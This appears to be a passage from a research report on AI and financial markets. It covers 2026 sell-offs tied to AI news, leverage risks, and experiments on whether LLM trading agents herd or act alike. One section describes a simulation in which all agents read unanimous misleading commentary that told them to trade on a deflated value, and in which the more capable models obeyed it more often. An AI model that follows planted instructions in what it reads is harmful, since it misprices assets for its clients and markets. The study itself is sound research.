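| LegalZoom | Online legal documents | Nearly 20% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal research and software | Nearly 18% |
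| RELX | Owner of LexisNexis, a legal database | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and tax information | 13% |
| London Stock Exchange Group | Market data and exchanges | 8.5% |
| Sage | Accounting software | 5.5% |
| Pearson | Educational publishing | 4% |

Reports of Thomson Reuters' fall range from 14% to 18%, probably because journalists took the price at different times of day. RELX had its largest one-day fall since 1988. If Thomson Reuters' shares normally move one for one with the Nasdaq 100, which fell 1.6%, their abnormal return was about −16%. The same rough method gave less than −2% for Microsoft after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in.

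ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* cites a Reuters estimate that software and services companies in the S&P 500 lost $830 billion of market value over six straight days of falls. A six-day run that ended that week must have started by 30 January, so the $830 billion probably includes losses from before most investors had heard of the plug-ins.

The plug-ins were probably the trigger for Tuesday's selling but only part of the cause. Investors had all of Monday to respond to Friday's announcement, yet the sell-off deepened on Tuesday. Oguh, Indyk and Masoni reported in *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) that only "some investors" named Anthropic as the main culprit that day. Thomson Reuters' shares had already lost nearly half their value in a year, and earlier that week National Bank of Canada had cut its target price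 for them from C$300 to C$190. The best evidence linking the plug-ins to the selling is that legal publishers, whose products overlap most with the legal plug-in, lost more than companies such as Sage and Pearson.

DIGIT, a technology news site, explained that investors had long thought data publishers were fairly safe from AI, because they own databases that nobody else has and lawyers trust their brands. But according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, the plug-ins threatened Thomson Reuters's legal database less than its software for automating legal work, which had become a major source of growth. A law firm might keep paying to search past cases but use a general-purpose agent to check its contracts.

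RELX and London Stock Exchange Group came under more selling pressure on 4 February, as Evans noted in *AI software sell-off* (2026). On 24 February Anthropic announced plug-ins that connect its agent to products from Docusign, FactSet, Intuit and Salesforce. Software shares jumped but did not fully recover their earlier losses, according to *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff*. The rebound suggests that some sellers had assumed the agent would replace these products, when it might also bring them customers.

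JFrog's shares fell after another Anthropic launch that month but had more than recovered by November, so investors who sold after the launch were wrong, at least over nine months. We can't tell from this whether those who sold Thomson Reuters or RELX were also wrong, because JFrog's business is too different from legal publishing.

### An essay that moved prices

On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The essay is set in 2028, after very capable AI agents have taken over many white-collar jobs and consumer spending has collapsed. Citrini stated clearly that it was not a prediction. Readers were already primed for it by an essay from earlier that month, in which the AI executive Matt Shumer argued that office workers should be afraid. Fortune (2026) put the views of Shumer's essay at 85 million.

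The next day the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost more than 800 points, or just under 2%, and only 27% of stocks rose. DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, called the essay the primary reason for the selling. The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* (2026) also blamed it for falls in technology and financial shares. But TheStreet Pro's *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now* reported that the financial media spent most of that day blaming President Trump's efforts to preserve his tariffs. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) gave the most defensible account, suggesting that fiction had helped to cause a market dip, perhaps for the first time.

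Citadel Securities, a large market maker, replied within days that the essay ignored basic macroeconomics, as Lichtenberg reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026). The money companies save by using agents goes to customers as lower prices or to owners as higher profits, and both groups can spend it. One weakness of the scenario is that it needs much of that spending not to happen.

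A poor forecast can still justify a small fall in prices if it makes investors take a bad outcome more seriously. Suppose the predicted crisis would halve share prices, and investors raise their estimate of its probability from 1% to 4%. Prices should then fall by about 1.5%, which is close to what happened. Traders could check the false headlines of 2013 and 2025 against the facts within minutes, but they could not quickly refute the essay because its story was set in 2028.

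### Why small changes in expectations move prices so much

A share gives its owner a claim on a company's future profits. Investors value a profit that is years away at less than the same profit today, because they have to wait for it and it may never arrive. The discount rate is the yearly return they demand for waiting and taking that risk. If profits grow at a steady rate forever and the company pays them all to shareholders, the share's price is:

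price = next year's profit ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The formula works only when the discount rate is above the growth rate. Real companies reinvest some of their profits and do not grow steadily, so the formula helps show how sensitive a price is but cannot determine the right price.

Take a company that will earn $5 a share next year, with a discount rate of 9% and expected growth of 5%. Its shares are worth $5 ÷ 0.04 = $125. The table gives the effect of three pieces of bad news:

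| News | Calculation | New price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected growth falls from 5% to 4% | $5 ÷ 0.05 | $100 | −20% |
| Discount rate rises from 9% to 9.5% | $5 ÷ 0.045 | $111 | −11% |
| Company loses all of next year's profit, but later profits are unaffected | $125 − ($5 ÷ 1.09) | $120 | −4% |

Losing a year's profit lowers the share price far less than a one-percentage-point cut in long-term growth. This company's shares would fall 14%, as RELX's did, if investors lowered their growth forecast only from 5% to about 4.35%. They could reasonably do that after reading about a new product, long before any customer cancelled a contract.

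This also helps explain why agents that work have moved share prices more than agents that fail. A company can usually limit and repair the loss when an agent deletes a database, but an agent that does legal work well could take business from legal publishers every year.

The February losses therefore do not belong in a count of agent failures. If the legal plug-in had invented clauses and missed deadlines, shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters would probably have risen. Better safeguards on agents would not have prevented the sell-off, and a more reliable legal agent would threaten these companies more. The losses would also far outweigh everything else in the count, since $830 billion is nearly two million times the quoted value of the tokens that the agent Lobstar Wilde gave away by mistake.

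Such a fall can happen even when a market is working well. An asset's fundamental value is what it is worth given the income it will yield. If a company's future income really has shrunk, a lower price brings its shares closer to their fundamental value. In the Flash Crash of 2010, by contrast, prices moved away from fundamental value and returned within half an hour.

### The trading halts in Seoul

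South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, depends heavily on Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which make memory chips for AI data centres. A circuit breaker stops trading for 20 minutes if the index stays more than 8% below the previous day's close for a minute. A fall of 15% brings another 20-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

The exchange halted trading on three days in June 2026:

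| Date | KOSPI at close | Change | Causes in news reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | 7,484.41 | −8.29% | Fear that chip makers' profits had peaked; interest rates |
| 23 June | 8,203.84 | −9.99% | Profit-taking; falls in US technology shares; cost of AI infrastructure |
| 26 June | 8,411.21 | −5.81% | Profit-taking; weaker demand for memory chips; overinvestment in AI |

The figures for 8 June are from Jun's *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle* (2026), and the closing figures for 26 June are from Jun's *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips* (2026). The halt on 26 June was the fifth of the year, according to Yonhap's *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

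Jun (2026), in *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%*, gives the fullest account of 23 June, the worst of the three days. At about 11:40 a.m. the exchange suspended program selling (orders for many shares sent by software) for five minutes. At 2:33 p.m. the circuit breaker stopped all trading, but the index fell further by the close. The Jerusalem Post's *Drama in Seoul* says the circuit breaker was triggered twice, but Jun describes only one halt of the whole market, so the newspaper probably also counted the pause in program selling.

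Foreign investors sold $3.8 billion more in shares than they bought that day, while small investors bought a record amount. An analyst at Kiwoom Securities, a Korean broker, blamed profit-taking in chip shares because oil prices, US bond yields and the dollar had barely changed. This is plausible because the KOSPI had risen 22% in the previous two weeks, but the analyst reached it by elimination, and it does little to explain why the selling happened that day. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks drop nearly 10 pct on big tech sell-offs* (2026) also cited worries about the cost of AI infrastructure in the United States and SpaceX's plan to borrow money.

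None of these reports names an AI agent's behaviour as a cause. The pause in program selling shows that software was placing some of the orders, but ordinary trading programs have done that for decades. The index fell even more on 28 July, by 10.84%. *'Black Tuesday'* (Lee, 2026) attributed that fall to a worldwide sell-off in chip shares and competition from a Chinese memory maker. It happened a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, so matching large falls to agent incidents by date alone could wrongly suggest a link.

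### The US fall of 5 November

On Thursday 5 November 2026, the S&P 500 closed down 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025. The Dow lost 3.4% and the Nasdaq Composite 5.5%. Among suppliers to AI data centres, Nvidia fell 9.3% and AMD 17.3%. The Nasdaq 100 alone lost $2.5 trillion of market value.

AP's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) gave three causes for the sell-off. Higher borrowing costs had made data centres more expensive to build, critics thought AI shares were in a bubble, and Democrats had just won the midterm elections, which raised the possibility that governments would pause data-centre construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that such pauses could threaten around 30% of the data-centre capacity the US is expected to add in 2028, according to *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted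 by Ya Libnan. Compton's *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (2026) also emphasised the election.

The election alone does not explain the timing of the sell-off. The overall US market had its best day in three months on Wednesday, when investors already knew that the Democrats had done well. But data-centre shares fell that day, so investors in those companies may have understood the result sooner. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) rightly noted that the coverage did not establish the election as the sole cause.

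The causes AP gave fit the repricing formula well. Higher interest rates raise the discount rate, and fewer data centres mean slower growth for the companies that supply them. For the $125 share in the example, a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the discount rate, or an equal drop in the growth rate, is enough to cause a fall as large as Nvidia's.

Agents' behaviour was not among the reported causes. It could have contributed indirectly if reports of out-of-control agents made voters more hostile to AI, but the only voter complaint AP specifies is higher power bills. Without polling that links such reports to voters' hostility, this remains speculation.

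On 20 November the S&P 500 fell a further 3.7%, leaving it more than 10% below its record of 6 October. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, again cited high valuations, heavy spending and opposition to data centres, as well as a scandal that had brought down Nvidia's chief executive. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading the day before, fell 9.1%. Researchers now have a listed company whose main business is AI models, so they no longer have to rely on Microsoft or Amazon as proxies. But if Anthropic's shares often move by 9% without any agent failing, only a very large reaction to a failure will stand out.

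### How debt could enlarge an agent's failure

The Bank of England's report of 26 November described "repeated swings" in what investors expected AI companies to earn. These swings had made markets more volatile, and existing weaknesses had amplified some of the price moves. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that hedge funds reducing their borrowing were among the amplifiers. But the Bank said that trouble in one market had spread little to others and that the UK financial system had been resilient.

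Borrowing amplifies a fall in share prices because it forces some investors to sell. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, borrows $200 million, and buys $300 million of AI shares. Its holdings are three times its own money, the most its lender allows. If the shares fall 10%, the holdings are worth $270 million, but the fund still owes $200 million, so only $70 million of its own money is left. To get back to its lender's limit, it must sell $60 million of shares, which cuts its holdings to $210 million. A 10% fall has forced the fund to sell more than a fifth of its shares, whatever it thinks they are worth. If many funds do this at once, their sales push prices down again.

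Such borrowing has probably grown. In July the Bank of England found that leverage in equity markets had "increased significantly", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026).

The companies have also borrowed heavily. The Bank expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, and puts their total debts and other commitments above $4 trillion. Worldwide, AI-related borrowing of all kinds had reached about $450 billion by early September, as Dina reported in *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026). On 5 November, the yearly cost of insuring $100 of debt owed by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to a record of nearly $12.70. A company that lenders distrust this much may have to cancel orders for chips, which lowers its suppliers' profits. The ECB's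 *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing, in which AI companies fund one another's purchases, makes it hard to tell how much demand is real.

Highly valued shares would fall further if an agent failure led investors to expect slower growth. Suppose governments responded to a serious failure by restricting the use of agents, and investors lowered their growth forecasts by half a percentage point. A company's shares would fall by about 6% if the gap between its discount rate and growth rate was 8 points, but by 20% if the gap was only 2 points because investors had expected very fast growth. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, told the BBC in October that everybody in AI was "currently priced to be a winner". In November he said weaker public trust was one of the things that could make AI investment a threat to financial stability, according to EconoTimes'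 *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). An agent's failure could weaken that trust, but the failures disclosed so far have not visibly changed what investors expect AI companies to earn.

The autumn falls give some reason for optimism, because the damage stayed mostly within AI shares even though the S&P 500 lost more than a tenth of its value in about six weeks. An agent failure that reduced expected profits by a similar amount might do no more damage. The Bank fears a more severe shock, in which investors who lose money on shares raise cash by selling government bonds and other assets around the world. A failure that also disabled banks' or brokers' systems would make this more likely, because funds would have to sell while many of the usual buyers could not trade.

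## Experiments on whether AI traders act alike

In experiments, AI trading agents rarely copy one another, but they often make the same trade because they react to information in the same way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) found that LLMs herded, or copied other traders, less than finance professionals did in a trading game. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found that more capable LLMs react more alike, and that they mispriced a share in a simulated market when all of them read the same misleading commentary. Neither finding has been tested in a real market.

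### A game that detects herding

Herding means ignoring one's own information, but market data don't show what information traders had. Economists therefore study it with games in which they control each player's information. In 2009, Cipriani and Guarino published one such experiment on 32 professionals from financial institutions in London. Hansen and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, gave nearly the same instructions to four LLMs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

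The players trade an asset that is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and its price starts at 50. Each player has a private signal, white or blue, that is right 70% of the time. White suggests the asset is worth 100, and blue suggests 0. Players take turns to buy one unit, sell one unit or do nothing. The others see the trade but not the signal behind it, and a computer then adjusts the price to reflect what the trade revealed.

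Players say what they would do with each colour of signal before learning which one they have. A player who would buy on either colour is ignoring their own information, which economists call a cascade. That player is herding if most earlier trades were purchases, and is a contrarian if most were sales.

In the standard game, following the signal is always the most profitable choice. Two purchases in a row raise the price from 50 to about 84. A player with a white signal should then value the asset at about 93 and buy, while a player with a blue signal should value it at about 70 and sell. Cipriani and Guarino also ran a slow-price game, in which the computer treats most trades as random noise. Two purchases raise the price only to about 58, so earlier trades contain information that the price does not yet reflect. Following the crowd can then be the most profitable choice.

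| Decision | Professionals, standard game | LLMs, standard game | Professionals, slow-price game | LLMs, slow-price game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on good signal, sell on bad ("rational") | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade on either signal (cascade) | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Do nothing on either signal | 12% | Under 1% | 17% | 0% |
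| Trade against both signals (error) | 3% | 0% | Under 1% | 0% |

The LLMs made rational decisions 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades made up 0% to 9% of the LLMs' decisions. Hansen and Lee's summary puts the professionals' share at about 20%, but that figure matches only the standard game.

Herding itself was uncommon even among the professionals, because many of their cascades went against the crowd or came when earlier purchases and sales were equal. In a revised version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) estimated that the professionals herded in about 5% of decisions in the standard game and 6% in the slow-price game. The LLMs never herded, so the two groups differed much less in herding than in rational decisions.

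The averages also hide large differences between models. In the standard game, Llama 3 made rational decisions 98% of the time, but Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 did so only 38% and 37% of the time, less often than the professionals. These two models often chose to do nothing on one of the signals.

### Why the LLMs did not follow the crowd

The LLMs avoided herding mostly because they ignored other players' trades, even when those trades contained useful information. In one round of the slow-price game, four purchases and one sale had moved the price to about 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that the asset was worth 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, as if nobody had traded yet. The correct values, given the earlier trades, were 96 and 83. Buying was the better choice with either signal, but Claude planned to sell if its signal was blue.

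Herding was the most profitable choice in more than a third of the LLMs' decisions in this game, but they never herded in those cases. The professionals also failed to herd in most of the cases where it was their most profitable choice.

A trading firm would probably adjust its agents to earn more. To imitate this, Hansen and Lee told the models when following the crowd was the best choice. In the slow-price game, the models then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. So LLMs can herd if told when to, but a real firm could not tell them because it does not know in advance when the crowd is right. Describing the model as a professional trader trained to maximise its firm's profits made little difference.

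Hansen and Lee also used these results to simulate 100 rounds of trading. Agents that herded when advised to do so usually brought the price to the asset's true value faster than the other agents or the professionals. In a few runs, however, the agents kept following early signals that were wrong, which left the price almost 100 units from the true value, the largest possible error.

In another test, the researchers changed only the colours of the signals. The models did as well as before when green meant good news and red meant bad news. When the colours were reversed, rational decisions in the slow-price game fell from 99% to 51%, and a quarter of all decisions were the opposite of what the signals implied. Those errors came from Claude 3.5, which got every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7 was not affected.

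A market full of Claude 3.5 agents would therefore have bought on bad news at the same time, without copying one another. Something similar could happen when real news no longer has its usual meaning. For example, a rise in unemployment sometimes lifts share prices because investors expect lower interest rates. Agents that treat it as bad news by default would all sell.

### Prices in markets made up of AI agents

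The trading game tests one decision at a time, with a computer setting the price. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) instead let LLMs set prices by trading with each other, in a type of market where people often pay far too much for shares. Each round, cash earns 5% interest and a share pays an average dividend of 0.7. The share's fundamental value is therefore 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14, and the researchers bought back every share at that price at the end.

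Each market had 20 copies of one model. The typical gap between the price and 14 was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o, 4.2 for Grok-2 and 5.1 for GPT-3.5. For the average price in 19 markets of human players, the gap was about 21. The LLMs' strategies varied less than people's. This uniformity did no harm as long as the shared strategy was to buy below 14 and sell above it.

Experiments with more models have produced less reassuring results. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran a similar market with 14 models. The typical gap was close to zero for DeepSeek V3 but more than 10 for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o Mini. The gap was about 0.2 for Llama 3.3 70B, a later model in the same family as Llama 3.1 70B, so a developer's update could change how a whole group of agents trades. On average, the agents expected recent price rises to continue, as human investors often do.

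Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied a market in which forecasts help to make themselves come true. (This is a different Saxena from the one in Wang and Saxena.) Six agents forecast the next price of an asset, and their forecasts determine its current price:

price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 accounts for the 5% interest rate. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60, which is the fundamental value. If all six forecast 100, the price is about 98, even though the fundamental value is still 60.

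The researchers tested 15 models, each in markets made up only of its own copies. Five formed bubbles, with prices above 300 for at least three rounds in a row. Three kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven formed no bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts.

Mixing models did not reliably prevent bubbles. Only two of six models formed bubbles when trading with their own copies, but a market of all six formed bubbles in about half of 50 runs. One reason is that some models changed their behaviour in response to the price. When trading with its own copies, Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly 60. In a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, which tend to follow trends, it soon began to follow trends too. It earned more than the other five and made prices more volatile.

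This result limits how far Hansen and Lee's findings apply to markets. Their LLMs ignored a list of other players' trades, but Gemini 3 Flash worked out what other agents were doing from the price and joined in because doing so was profitable. Whether an LLM follows the crowd seems to depend on the model and on how the market rewards following.

### How alike different models are

Ross and colleagues measured similarity between models directly. They gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They then split each model's trade into two parts:

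trade = λ × (fundamental value − price) + remainder

The first part corrects mispricing, and λ measures how strongly the model trades to correct it. Suppose a share worth $120 trades at $100, and a model with a λ of 1.25 buys 30 shares. The $20 gap accounts for 25 of them (1.25 × 20). The other 5 are the remainder, perhaps because the model also tends to buy shares that have been rising.

The remainder is not necessarily a mistake, since a rising price or an analyst's opinion can contain useful information. Its effect on the market depends on whether agents share it. If half of the agents buy five extra shares and the other half sell five extra, the price does not change. If all of them buy five extra, the price rises for a reason unrelated to the gap.

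Among the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, the remainders were more alike in pairs of more capable models, as measured by two general tests of ability unrelated to trading. The models' average capability and whether they came from the same company together explained about half of the variation between pairs, but coming from the same company had no detectable effect of its own. A bank that chooses a different AI company from its rivals may therefore still end up with an agent that trades much as theirs do.

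The link with capability is less certain than the statistics suggest. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could influence the whole result. The paper also gives the number of models tested as seven in the text but eight in an appendix.

Research outside trading also suggests that AI models act alike. Ross and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 LLMs in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Wang and Saxena cite another in which ten LLM forecasters in a prediction market provided only about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters.

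### Why more agents do not cancel a shared reaction

A crowd is often more accurate than its members because their separate mistakes cancel out. This works less well when the mistakes are related. Ross and colleagues use a standard formula for how much the average remainder of N agents varies:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

σ² is the variance of one agent's remainder. ρ is the average correlation between two agents' remainders, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

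The formula comes from adding up the variance of all N agents, σ² each, and the shared variation of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs, ρσ² each. Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the average. As N grows, (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N shrinks towards zero but ρσ² stays the same, so adding agents cannot reduce the variance below ρσ².

In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. The table shows what the formula gives for larger groups:

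| Number of agents | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if agents were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.00002 |

Increasing the number of agents from 10 to 1,000 would cut the variance of their average remainder by 99% if the agents were independent, but only by about 10% with the measured correlation. At that correlation, averaging over 1,000 agents reduces the variance about as much as averaging over two independent ones.

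The researchers checked the formula only for groups of two to eight drawn from their small set of models, so the figures for 10 and 1,000 agents are extrapolations. They also averaged five answers from each model in each scenario, which removes some of the randomness in individual decisions. The correlation between real agents would therefore probably be below 0.48. The floor should be about the same, because random differences between individual answers don't affect what the agents have in common.

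The floor does not show how far a price would move, because that also depends on how much money the agents control and how quickly they trade.

### When everyone reads the same commentary

To see what shared reactions do to prices, Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one share over 100 rounds. The share's fundamental value starts at 100, jumps to 120 a third of the way through and drops to 90 after two-thirds. LLM agents trade alongside "noise traders", which buy and sell at random. After each round the price changes according to a simple rule:

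new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) ÷ number of agents

δ sets how strongly orders move the price. For example, if δ is 0.5 and 100 agents together buy 200 more shares than they sell, the price rises by 1.

When the agents had accurate information, acting alike helped keep the price close to the fundamental value. The gap shrank as the researchers replaced more noise traders with LLMs. In markets with only LLMs, the average gap was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini had the smallest gap because it had the highest λ and so placed the largest orders to correct a given gap.

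The researchers then added eight pieces of market commentary to what every agent read in every round. Ordinary comments that pointed in different directions did little harm, and the LLMs still priced the share better than noise traders did. In the misleading version, all eight comments said that the displayed fundamental value was 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower estimate. Pricing errors then grew as the proportion of LLMs rose. In markets with only LLMs, the errors were five to seven times as large as in markets with only noise traders.

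Suppose the price is 100 when the true value jumps to 120. An agent that believes the commentary and takes 25% off the displayed value gets 90, so it sells a share that it should buy. The next table gives the percentage of orders that pushed the price towards the true value in markets with only LLMs:

| Model | Ordinary commentary | Misleading commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 68% |
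| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

Sonnet, which scores highest of the three on general tests, did worse than the 50% or so that tossing a coin would give. This fits the paper's argument that better models can create riskier markets, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Sonnet may instead have done worse because it was better at following the instructions in the commentary.

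### Agents that don't copy each other can still be wrong together

Hansen and Lee's results differ from those of Ross and colleagues largely because of the information the agents received. In Hansen and Lee's trading game, a computer drew each player's signal separately, whereas every agent in Ross and colleagues' simulated market read the same misleading comments. An agent that relies on what it reads and ignores other traders is good at avoiding herding, but it has little protection when all the agents read the same false information.

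Suppose 100 agents each receive an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, and each trades on its own signal. The chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in 10,000. If all 100 receive the same signal, there is a 30% chance that they are all wrong. Each agent is equally accurate in both cases, and none copies another.

Hansen and Lee acknowledge this in their revised paper. They argue that agents that rely on their own information could make reactions to news more varied, but that traders' signals could become more alike if they use AI to interpret the news. These traders could be people, and the revised paper cites a study of ChatGPT outages which found that investors already use the chatbot enough to affect trading. Correlated behaviour could therefore spread through AI advice even if few firms let agents place orders.

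LLMs may also be poor at acting differently from one another when they have a reason to. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments by Ballestero and colleagues with coordination games, in which a player's reward depends on whether others make the same choice. People made more varied choices when the game rewarded it, but LLMs' choices stayed about as similar as before. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) points to LLMs' limited ability to randomise as an explanation. In a falling market, an agent may get a better price by selling when others are not, which is impossible if they all sell at the same time.

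Herding and correlated behaviour are likely to need different safeguards. Herding depends on seeing what others do, so it may weaken if traders receive reliable information of their own. Correlated agents may each have plenty of information, but from the same source. Pausing trading will help them only if someone corrects that information in the meantime, as the White House did with the false tariff report in 2025.

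Using models from several AI companies may not be enough either, since Ross and colleagues found no benefit from doing so. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulated synchronized selling and also found that mixing providers did not reduce market-wide sales, but that making the automatic selling rules less alike did reduce them.

### How far the results apply to real markets

The misleading commentary is the most artificial part of Ross and colleagues' simulation. The comments included instructions for adjusting the value the agents had been shown, not just a false fact for them to judge, and all eight comments agreed in every round. An agent that followed the instructions completely would almost automatically make large pricing errors. The test therefore measures how readily LLMs accept a false instruction as well as how similarly they reason.

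A useful test would give agents equally false but conflicting comments, so that some thought the share was too expensive and others thought it was too cheap. If prices then stayed close to the true value, it would mean the shared source caused the original errors. The paper's results with ordinary commentary cannot show this, because that commentary did not tell agents to distrust the displayed value. It would also help to show the misleading comments to people, who might believe eight unanimous analysts too. Noise traders are a weak comparison because they do not read anything.

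The simulation leaves out some of the dangers in a real market. Its price rule uses the average order per agent, so doubling the number of agents does not increase the pressure on the price. Buyers never disappear, so the simulation cannot produce a collapse in liquidity like the one in 2010. With only one share, it cannot show whether trouble would spread to others. The simulation also leaves out some protection, because the only traders besides the LLMs are noise traders. In a real market, an investor who had not read the commentary could profit by buying the underpriced share.

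The results also rest on few runs, with five per condition using accurate information and three per condition using the added commentary. That is probably enough to detect an error five times the baseline, but not to rank the models with confidence.

Developers have since replaced all the models in the trading game and the simulated market. Newer models may be harder to fool, although all three newer LLMs that Wang and Saxena tested sold their whole position after reading the fake Emulex press release. If similarity does increase with capability, newer models could make fewer mistakes but share more of the ones they still make. To test this, researchers would need to give a current group of models the same 64 scenarios, then compare how often they are wrong and how often they are wrong together.

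## A simulation of AI advisers that sell at the same time

Investors whose portfolios follow similar automatic rules can all sell on the same day, even if they don't share an opinion about the market. Such selling added to the crash of October 1987, although regulators disagreed about how much. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Saurabh Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated AI agents that manage clients' savings under similar rules. In the simulation, the agents' selling deepened sudden market falls. Varying the rules and slowing the trades helped a great deal, but spreading clients across more AI companies did not. Nobody has yet observed synchronized selling among real AI agents.

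### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a computer-based strategy that pension funds and other large investors used to limit their losses. It sold shares as prices fell and bought them as prices rose. A simple version sets a floor, the lowest value the investor will accept, and ties the shareholding to the amount above it:

shares held = multiplier × (portfolio value − floor)

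A $100 million portfolio with a floor of $80 million and a multiplier of 3 holds $60 million of shares and $40 million of cash. If share prices fall 10%, the shares are worth $54 million and the whole portfolio $94 million. The formula now gives 3 × ($94 million − $80 million) = $42 million of shares, so the fund has to sell $12 million, more than a fifth of its remaining shares. Typical models required sales of about that size after a 10% fall, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for the US government.

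The rule is reasonable for one fund. But by October 1987, investors had placed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, roughly 2% to 3% of the US market. Prices began to fall on Wednesday 14 October because of poor trade figures and a plan to end tax benefits for company takeovers. By Friday evening the market was down about 10%. Under their formulas, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out that these sales were coming, so they sold first and hoped to buy back at lower prices.

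On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%, by far its largest one-day fall until then. Portfolio insurers sold index futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of futures sales excluding those by market makers. Three of them also sold almost $2 billion of shares directly, and one institution sold 13 batches of nearly $100 million each. Arbitrageurs spread the fall from the futures market to the stock exchange, as they did again in 2010. But the insurers completed only a small fraction of the sales their formulas required. The task force estimated that the required sales for those few days totalled $20 billion to $30 billion, far more than the market could absorb.

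*A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007), a Federal Reserve staff paper, explains that official bodies disagreed about how much this selling mattered. The SEC thought portfolio insurance had made selling faster and more concentrated, and might have put off buyers who could not tell how much more was coming. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the insurers sold their futures, called portfolio insurance one of many sources of selling and too small to explain the crash. The acting chairman of the CFTC said trading records did not fit the theory of a downward spiral.

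Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, raised a different objection, that the insurers' share of trading overstates how much selling the new strategy added. Investors had long sold shares to cut their losses, and some of those who adopted portfolio insurance would probably have sold anyway. In his survey of investors just after the crash, only 5.5% of institutions used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% had some kind of stop-loss policy. Likewise, the effect of AI agents depends on whether they sell more, or sooner, than the people and programs they replace.

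### How the simulated advisers work

In Kohli's simulation, each client has an agent that works through four steps:

1. The agent forms a view of 20 shares. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part comes from the company that supplies the agent's model, and part reflects the client's own circumstances. The agent also expects recent price trends to continue.
2. It chooses an allocation. Clients normally keep between 30% and 90% of their money in shares, and the agent shifts some of it towards the shares it prefers. It updates this plan only when the client talks to it. The chance of a conversation is 10% after a day when the market did not move, and 40% after a move twice the normal size.
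3. It checks the portfolio's risk every day, whether or not the client has been in touch.
4. It trades at once if the client's holdings are too far from the plan.

The risk check causes most of the trouble. Half of the agents cut a client's shareholding when the portfolio's recent volatility rises above a target. The target for a client who normally keeps 60% in shares is 12% a year, so if volatility reaches 24%, the agent halves the holding. Three in ten agents have a loss limit. They halve the holding when the portfolio is more than 15% below its peak, and restore it once that loss has shrunk to 7.5%.

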